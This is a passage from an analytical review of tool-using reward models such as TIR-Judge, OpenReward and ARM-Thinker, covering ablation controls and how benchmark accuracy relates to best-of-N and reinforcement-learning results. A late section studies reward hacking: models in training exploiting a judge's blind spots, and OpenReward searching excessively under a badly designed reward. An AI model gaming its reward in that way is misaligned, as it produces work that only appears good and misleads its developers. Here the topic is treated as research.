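This test covers only one of the three benchmarks behind ARM-Thinker's headline gain of 16.2 points. RewardBench 2 contains only text, so the zoom and page tools don't apply, and training probably accounts for even more of the 12.5-point gain there. The 5.4 points are also an average over three tracks with different tools. A rise of about 16 points on instruction following alone, where the validators may repeat the computation that produced the label, would be enough to produce that average.

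### Why switching tools off is an imperfect control

A better control would be a second model trained from the same base on the same examples, but with no tools at any stage. If that model scored $U$ on ARMBench-VL, the tools would account for $64.6-U$ points. Using ARM-Thinker with its tools off as a substitute assumes that $U$ is 59.2, but the true value could be higher or lower.

The 5.4-point gain may overstate how much the tools help, because ARM-Thinker learned to rely on them. During training, it could enlarge a small part of an image before choosing between two descriptions of it. Without the zoom tool, it has to judge from the whole image, which it practised less. A model trained without the tool would have practised this throughout. If that model scored 62%, the gain from the tools would be 2.6 points instead of 5.4.

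But training with tools may also improve judgement without them. A model trained with enlarged crops can learn which small details separate a right answer from a wrong one, and may still use those details without the tool. If a model trained without tools scored 55%, the tools would account for 9.6 points, including some of the 13.1 that seem to come from training alone.

Ding and colleagues also compared three reward designs during reinforcement learning. When rewarded only for accuracy and format, the model averaged about 0.7 tool calls and finished at 77.5% accuracy. A constant bonus for calling a tool raised these figures to about 1.15 calls and 78.5%. Their design, which adds a bonus when successful calls accompany a correct answer, settled at about 1.12 calls and had the highest accuracy of the three.

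The experiment measures the effect of rewarding tool calls, which was one point for the constant bonus. The paper takes the result for the first design as confirmation that tools are indispensable, but that model still called tools, so its result can't show how a model without them would perform.

### TIR-Judge trained without an interpreter

As a stronger control for TIR-Judge, Xu and colleagues trained a second judge on identical data but disabled code execution during reinforcement learning. The judge with tools was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, but the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety in RM-Bench.

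These results fit the kinds of tasks that a Python interpreter can check. If the judge with tools had improved equally on every kind of task, a general difference between the two training runs would have been a more likely explanation. The small losses on chat and safety suggest that learning to use the interpreter makes the judge worse at tasks where code doesn't help.

The two judges can learn from different examples even when their training data is identical, because the training algorithm skips any prompt on which all of a judge's sampled verdicts are right or all are wrong. If a text-only judge miscounts letters on every attempt, it learns nothing from that prompt, while a judge with an interpreter sometimes gets it right and can learn from it. This advantage comes from the tool, so the comparison should include it.

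The choice of data is harder to separate from the tool. About 81% of TIR-Judge's 26,361 training examples cover instruction following, maths, code and other reasoning. A team trying to build the best text-only judge might have chosen a different mix, so the control measures what the interpreter adds with this training set.

Scores by category are another rough check on how much the tools contribute. On RM-Bench's pairwise test, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B gains 9.0 points over its base model on maths, 7.4 on code, 5.3 on safety and 1.5 on chat. The safety gain probably comes from training alone, because the reward discouraged tool calls on safety prompts. Some of the gains on maths and code may therefore come from training too, but the safety result doesn't show how much, because training may improve some kinds of judgement more than others.

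Xu and colleagues attribute TIR-Judge's improvement to better code and better reasoning. They cite a drop in syntax errors from 4.95% for Qwen3-8B with the interpreter to 1.20% for TIR-Judge-Zero. But TIR-Judge-Distill has a syntax error rate of 3.65% and still beats Qwen3-8B with the interpreter by 7.3 points on PPE Correctness, so fewer syntax errors can explain only a small part of that lead. Choosing better checks and drawing the right conclusions from their results probably matter more.

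### OpenReward and a text-only judge trained on the same pairs

Hu and colleagues used RM-R1, the judge that reasons in text, as their control. They trained it further on OpenReward's 27,000 pairs, then compared it with OpenReward on the in-domain test sets.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.17% |
| RM-R1 after training on the same pairs | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.00% |
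| OpenReward | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.33% |

Training on the pairs raised RM-R1's average by 13.8 points, which left it 23.3 points below OpenReward. RM-R1 therefore closed 37% of the original gap without any search, and just over half of the gap on the scientific questions. Some of this improvement may come from clues in the wording of the answers.

The remaining 23.3 points reflect other differences besides search. OpenReward started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, while RM-R1 had already learned to judge from more than 70,000 other examples. The two judges also use different prompts, and OpenReward's training gave extra reward for suitable tool choices when the verdict was correct. If Hu and colleagues' software failed to read some of RM-R1's verdicts, as may have happened on RewardBench, part of RM-R1's 13.8-point gain could come from learning a format the software could read.

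Even so, search probably accounts for a large part of the difference on these sets. When Hu and colleagues rewarded a version of OpenReward only for correct verdicts, it avoided searching and its performance dropped noticeably. That version is close to a control trained on the same data without search, although it could still search.

A search in a reward model's transcript doesn't prove that the results decided its verdict. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a user asks how foreign influences shaped Romania's cultural identity. RM-R1 prefers Answer B for its numbered list of five influences. OpenReward already favours Answer A as more detailed before it searches Wikipedia. It then finds material on Slavic influences that is consistent with A, and picks A. Replacing the search results with unrelated pages and counting how many verdicts changed would show how much OpenReward relies on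 those results.

### Tools for models that have not learned to use them

ARM-Thinker's base model scored 25.1 points lower on V* Bench with tools than without them. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to the model rarely calling tools without training, but a model that ignored its tools should score about the same as it would without them. The longer prompt, failed calls or answers in the wrong format may have caused the drop. If so, ARM-Thinker's training partly taught it to cope with the tool setup.

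Qwen3-8B, TIR-Judge's base model, also gained almost nothing from an interpreter. These are its pairwise scores:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with interpreter | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| IFBench | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| CodeJudgeBench | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| RewardBench | 87.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 77.9% | 77.3% | 83.7% |
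| JudgeBench | 67.5% | 65.9% | 72.0% |

In the pointwise format, its score on IFBench fell from 55.9% to 27.1%. Most of the Qwen3 results fit Xu and colleagues' statement that the interpreter brought these models gains of less than 1% or made them worse, but Qwen3-4B gained 5.2 points on RM-Bench and 5.8 on JudgeBench in the pointwise format. Its accuracy on the code in RM-Bench rose from 38.4%, well below chance, to 58.6%. If the low starting score reflects missing verdicts, the tool prompt may have helped mainly by getting the model to finish its judgments.

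Stronger models can benefit without special training when a tool suits the task. An interpreter raised Gemini-2.5-Flash from 75.0% to 84.0% on the IFEval part of PPE Correctness, where programs can check whether a response follows the instructions. It lowered the model's RewardBench score from 93.4% to 90.1%. On OpenReward's test sets, search raised GPT-4o's average from 54.07% to 62.80%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gained 4.9 points, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 1.7.

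These models judge the answers a second time after searching, and the second judgment may have helped even without the search results. A fair control would have the models judge twice without new evidence.

A small model can also do better if software divides the work into steps. Xu and colleagues ran RewardAgent, the system of prompted checks by Peng and colleagues, with Qwen3-8B as its language model. It scored 73.0% on IFEval, compared with 58.4% for Qwen3-8B judging alone and 58.0% for ArmoRM, the scalar reward model inside the system. Qwen3-8B can evidently write useful checks when it gets a separate prompt for each step. Training may therefore add most by teaching a judge to decide when and what to check. RewardAgent's fixed steps suited other tasks less well. On JudgeBench it scored 59.4%, compared with 67.5% for Qwen3-8B alone.

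### A tool or a better prompt

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added tools to existing judges without training them, so training cannot explain any gain. Their system first prompts a language model to assess whether each response would benefit from a web-based fact check, running code or a maths check. It then runs the chosen tools and gives the results to a language model for the final verdict. If no tool seems useful, the system uses the original judge.

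| Test | Original judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5-Turbo, short prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |

The ArenaHard prompt, taken from an existing benchmark, gives detailed instructions and asks the judge to write its own answer first. On long factual answers, switching from the short prompt to this one and changing how the software read the verdict raised GPT-4o's accuracy without tools by 15 points. Tools therefore seem to add 18 points with the short prompt but only 2 with the ArenaHard prompt. The scores with tools are almost equal because the system fell back on the original judge for at most 2.2% of these items. The size of the gain thus depends mostly on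 how weak the original judge was.

The programming results are stronger evidence for tools, because GPT-4o reached only 38% accuracy even with the better prompt. Each pair contained an existing correct solution and a faulty one written by GPT-4, and all the original judges preferred the faulty one more than half the time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that language models may favour text like their own. Running the code corrected the preference for faulty solutions. Of the 34 points gained over the ArenaHard judge, the first 12 only bring accuracy up to chance, and the other 22 raise it above chance.

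Tools did not help in every case. On 116 maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the versions with tools reached only about 56%. The ArenaHard judge did better without tools on these problems, though tools improved its score on RewardMATH, another set of maths pairs. On simple coding tasks, where the GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%, running code lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. On chat and safety items from RewardBench, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, partly because the system used no tools on 73.9% of them.

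Findeis and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by hand. In 9 cases the system chose the wrong tool, for instance by checking facts when the better response was a refusal. In 18 cases the judge was wrong both with and without tools, and tools can't correct a judge that uses the wrong criteria to compare responses.

Even this experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tools, because the system also adds its own steps and prompts. Running the same steps with empty tool results would show how much the extra prompting contributes.

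### Choosing which video frames to look at

In *VR-Thinker*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that judges generated videos. It starts with a small sample of frames, eight by default, and can request more before giving its verdict. Like ARM-Thinker, it is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Wang and colleagues tested the value of these requests by replacing the frames VR-Thinker asked for with random frames from the same video. Accuracy dropped clearly, so the gain doesn't come just from seeing more of the video. But random frames could also be worse than no extra frames, since a model that asks for the end of a video and receives the beginning may draw the wrong conclusion. The experiment shows that well-chosen frames are better than random ones, but it doesn't measure how much VR-Thinker gains over a model trained on the same videos without frame requests.

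Longer videos offer an indirect test of how much the tools help, because a fixed sample of frames misses more of a longer video. Wang and colleagues compared VR-Thinker with UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that reasons only in text after seeing its initial frames. The table shows VR-Thinker's lead in percentage points, excluding tied pairs.

| Benchmark | All items | Longest 10% of videos | Longest 10% of prompts |
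|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 1.9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 3.7 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

On all three benchmarks, the lead grows more with long videos than with long prompts. This would be expected if requesting frames helps, since a longer prompt makes the task harder without leaving more of the video unseen. The 2026 conference abstract of *VR-Thinker* repeats the accuracies used to calculate the leads on all items.

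VR-Thinker trained only on video preferences, including the training split of MJ-Bench-Video, while UnifiedReward-Think trained on a mixture of image and video tasks. Part of VR-Thinker's lead on long videos could therefore come from more training on video.

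## Whether a higher benchmark score makes a more useful reward model

Developers use reward models mainly to choose among sampled answers (best-of-N) and to provide the training signal for another model. Benchmarks test neither use directly. Their answers are fixed, usually two per question, and come from other models, whereas in practice the reward model judges answers from the developer's own model, often many at a time. During training, that model also changes in response to the reward model's judgments, so it can learn to produce answers that the reward model misjudges.

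### From two answers to sixteen

A simple calculation shows how accuracy on pairs relates to best-of-N. Suppose a judge compares sixteen answers in a knockout tournament with four rounds. Each answer is correct with probability $p_0$, and the judge picks the correct answer from a mixed pair with probability $a$. If its mistakes are independent, the probability that an answer still in the tournament after round $k+1$ is correct is

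$$p_{k+1}=p_k^2+2a\,p_k(1-p_k)$$

The first term covers matches between two correct answers, and the second covers mixed pairs that the judge gets right. After four rounds, the winner is correct this often:

| Correct answers in the sample | Judge right on 80% of mixed pairs | Judge right on 90% of mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 65% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 80% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The same 10-point improvement in the judge adds about 17 points when correct answers are rare and less than 1 point when they are common. Both figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, which real mistakes aren't. If the judge picks a persuasive wrong answer in the first round, it will probably pick it in the next three as well.

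### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results. An open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote sixteen answers to each question from seven tests of maths, code, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The reward models' average benchmark scores and the average test scores of their selected answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

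The Factuality subset correlated most strongly with the results, and Math predicted results on maths and code especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests requires the skills these two subsets measure.

The choice of answer-writing model favoured a high correlation. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but so many of their sixteen answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation of 0.87 applies to a fairly weak model whose answers vary in quality. The benchmark is probably less predictive for a stronger model, at least on tests that the model already does well on.

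### RewardBench 2 and reinforcement learning

For the second use, Malik and colleagues ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with 17 scalar reward models. Each run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. These are six of the 17 reward models:

| Reward model's base model and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
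|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, trained for longer | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data with flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

(The last two columns average different tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

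The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking answers, but training with it improved the starting model by only 0.4 points, about as little as training with a reward model that scored below chance. The reward model that helped most in training scored 17 points lower on the benchmark.

Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch. The reward model needs to come from the same line of models as the model being trained, and its training prompts should resemble those used in PPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, but even that relationship was too distant. They also found in a separate test that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers from their own base model or its relatives, which may be part of the reason.

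Among the nine reward models that matched the setup and scored at least 49.8 on the benchmark, the score hardly mattered. Their benchmark scores span 19 points, but the PPO results all lie between 59.5 and 60.7. Correlations calculated from the published scores also depend heavily on which reward models they include:

| Correlation of RewardBench 2 with | All 17 reward models | Without the three weakest |
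|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 |

The three weakest reward models were trained on flipped labels, and no developer would choose them. Among the other 14, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO performance is negative because the mismatched models have high benchmark scores. These models also score well on RM-Bench, PPE and the first RewardBench, so using one of those benchmarks instead wouldn't have helped.

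This agrees with earlier work by Frick and colleagues, who found in 2024 that top reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results in training.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model. This would be affordable for TIR-Judge, since Xu and colleagues put the cost of training the 8B version at about $690 without a teacher model, or $340 with one. Whether a judge with tools needs to match the model being trained is an open question, because all 17 reward models in the PPO experiment were scalar. A program's output doesn't depend on which model the judge was built from, but what the judge chooses to check might.

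Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, which found that a reward model's usefulness in training also depends on how much its scores vary between answers to the same prompt. This matters for pointwise judges because they can give several answers the same score. In group-based training, an answer's signal is its reward minus the group's average, so if the judge rated all eight answers in a group 9 out of 10, a chat model would learn nothing from that prompt.

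### Choosing answers with TIR-Judge

Xu and colleagues tested TIR-Judge on best-of-N with problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. They report gains of 3.9 to 6.7 points over the text-only judge RRM-7B. Both figures match the counts in their appendix for TIR-Judge-Zero 8B in the pairwise format. On AIME 2024, it picked a correct answer 76 times out of 120, compared with 68 for RRM. On BigCodeBench, it picked a working program 1,462 times out of 3,417, compared with 1,328 for RRM.

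The AIME gains depend on which model wrote the answers. Each of four models wrote sixteen answers per problem for the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. The table combines the results for the two weaker models and for the two stronger ones, so each count of problems solved is out of 120.

| Models that wrote the answers | Average single answer | Majority vote | RRM-7B | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
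| Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-32B | 17 | 25 | 38 | 52 |
| Qwen-3-32B (thinking) and an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

With the weaker models, using TIR-Judge to pick an answer solved three times as many problems as taking a single answer. With the stronger ones, it did no better than RRM or a majority vote, which needs no judge. This fits the knockout calculation, since a better judge helps most when correct answers are rare. Even the stronger models failed on about a fifth of the problems, but a better judge could not have helped with some of those, because all sixteen answers may have been wrong.

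The AIME results are also uncertain because each year has only 30 problems. If the 120 results were independent, the 6.7-point gain on AIME 2024 would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The BigCodeBench gain is smaller but more reliable, with a margin of about 2.3 points under the same assumption. But three models attempted the same 1,139 tasks, so the results are not independent and the true margin may be wider.

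The judging format mattered more in use than on the benchmark. On the MATH part of PPE Correctness, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scores 94.0% when judging pairs (pairwise) and 88.0% when scoring answers one at a time (pointwise). On the AIME answers from the two weaker models, it solved 52 problems pairwise but only 28 pointwise. Ties probably explain much of this, because Xu and colleagues broke ties for the highest score by majority vote, and the majority answer from these two models was usually wrong. RRM-7B also scores 88.0% on MATH but solved 38 AIME problems, so two judges with the same benchmark accuracy can differ considerably in use.

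On CodeJudgeBench, TIR-Judge-Zero 4B, judging pointwise, is 7.8 points less accurate than the 8B pairwise judge. On BigCodeBench, however, the 4B judge picked a working program 1,470 times, slightly more often than the 8B judge.

### Training a chat model with OpenReward

Hu and colleagues used OpenReward to pick pairs of better and worse answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several answers each. They then trained two chat models on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. They did the same with RM-R1 for comparison.

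| Chat model | Judge that chose the pairs | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | None (before training) | 32.19 | 38.17 | 42.33 | 37.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | RM-R1 | 32.07 | 38.23 | 43.69 | 37.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | OpenReward | 34.03 | 38.60 | 44.56 | 39.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None (before training) | 39.04 | 48.55 | 50.19 | 45.93 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | RM-R1 | 41.00 | 48.81 | 51.53 | 47.11 |
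| Qwen-2.5-7B | OpenReward | 43.33 | 50.63 | 50.12 | 48.03 |

OpenReward's lead over RM-R1 is about one point for both chat models. For the 7B model, the lead comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and from MMLU-Pro. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the 7B model trained with OpenReward scored 1.4 points below the one trained with RM-R1 and no higher than before training. Hu and colleagues nonetheless print OpenReward's TriviaQA score in bold, as if it were the best. Choosing better-supported answers for training doesn't necessarily teach a model new facts, which may be why OpenReward didn't help most with factual questions, as a judge that searches for evidence might be expected to.

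The experiment also lacks a control model trained on UltraFeedback's original labels, which would have shown whether a judge that searches improves on those labels or only approximates them. OpenReward agrees with the labels 75.18% of the time, compared with 68.87% for RM-R1. With one score per model and no margins of error, a one-point lead is weak evidence, though it is in the same direction for both model sizes.

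### Judges of tool calls

Reward models that judge other models' tool calls have a more direct use, because a wrong call can break an agent's whole task. Agarwal and colleagues report that IBM's ToolRM improves results by up to 25% on average when it picks the best of several sampled calls. They tested it on benchmarks outside its training data, including API-Bank, ToolAlpaca and SealTools. It is unclear from the abstract whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. The models that wrote the calls ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, with small ones included to see how much the reward model could help them. If the 25% maximum comes from a small model, it is weak evidence about larger models, whose first attempt is more often right.

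Agarwal and colleagues also used ToolRM to filter training data, and they report that fine-tuning on considerably less data produced better models. A scalar reward model suits filtering because it can score a large dataset without writing a judgement for every example.

Li and colleagues tested their ToolRM, which generates written judgements, on ACEBench, another benchmark of tool use. They report that it helps both to select the best of several responses and to correct a response using a written critique. Accuracy on pairs hardly measures how well a model helps with correction, because a judge can give a vague or mistaken reason for picking the better of two calls and still get full credit. To repair a call, an agent needs a critique that identifies the wrong parameter.

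### When the trained model exploits the judge

A rare weakness barely affects a reward model's benchmark score but can dominate the results when the model is used. Suppose a judge always gives the highest score to answers with a certain flaw, and 1% of a model's answers have it. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by at most about 2 points. But when the judge chooses the best of 16 sampled answers, it picks a flawed one 15% of the time, and with 64 answers this rises to 47%. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it makes rewarded answers more common, until most answers may have the flaw.

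Tools should remove some of these weaknesses. A confident tone can't change the output of a word counter, and a good search can expose an invented fact that a text-only judge would have accepted. But a tool checks only what the judge uses it to check, and a model in training can learn to pass that check and neglect everything else. In the example of the letter with at least 40 O's, Response B reaches 60 partly through garbled text such as "THEREOOVER", and TIR-Judge's program counts those O's like any others. The response failed only because it contained lower-case text, so a garbled letter entirely in capitals might well have passed.

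Search has a similar limit, because a judge that relies on retrieved pages inherits their errors and omissions. An answer can also agree with a page without answering the question well.

Judges can also exploit their own training reward. When Hu and colleagues rewarded OpenReward's tool choices even after a wrong verdict, the model began to search excessively in both training and testing. It did not do so under the standard reward, which requires a correct verdict. This result shows that rewards for tool use need careful design, but it does not show whether a chat model could exploit the finished judge.

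The experiments with TIR-Judge and OpenReward barely test whether a model would learn to exploit the judge. Best-of-16 selects among answers from a model that is not trained on the verdicts. In Hu and colleagues' DPO experiment, OpenReward chose the pairs from existing answers, so the chat model could not try new answers and be rewarded for flaws that OpenReward overlooks. Xu and colleagues leave training other models with TIR-Judge to future work. Some exploitation could also be missing from the PPO results for RewardBench 2, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs. If a model improved at first and then got worse as it learned to exploit the reward model, the reported checkpoint would come from before the decline.

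A direct test would run reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, once with the tool-using judge and once with a text-only judge trained on the same data. People or held-out tests would measure the quality of the answers at regular intervals. If the judge's scores kept rising while measured quality fell, the model would be exploiting the judge. The better judge would be the one that the model began to exploit later or not at all.

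### Comparing gains on benchmarks with gains in use

These comparisons put the lead on a benchmark next to the lead in the nearest available test of use, both in percentage points.

| Comparison | Lead on a benchmark | Lead in use |
|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B over RRM-7B, maths | 6.0 (MATH in PPE Correctness) | 5.8 (AIME, both years) |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B over RRM-7B, code | 5.9 (CodeJudgeBench) | 3.9 (BigCodeBench) |
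| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B over RRM-7B, instructions | 27.2 (IFEval in PPE Correctness) | 4.7 (best-of-N on IFEval) |
| OpenReward over RM-R1 | 37.2 (in-domain sets); 6.3 (UltraFeedback) | 0.9 (7B chat model after DPO) |
| Llama-based reward model over the Tulu-based one with the best PPO result | 17.3 (RewardBench 2) | 4.9 (best-of-16); −6.2 (PPO) |

The lead in use is smaller than the benchmark lead in every row, but dividing one by the other wouldn't meaningfully show how much of a benchmark gain carries over to use. The benchmark column measures how often a judge is right, while the other measures how often a different model's answers are right after the judge has helped. That model's own ability limits the second number.

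In the instruction-following row, TIR-Judge's 4.7-point lead over RRM is large relative to the possible gain. The two models that wrote the IFEval answers already succeeded on about 80% of prompts with a single answer, so even a perfect judge could have added at most about 20 points. Across both models, single answers failed 211 times out of 1,082. Selection by RRM reduced the failures by 9%, to 192, while selection by TIR-Judge reduced them by a third, to 141.
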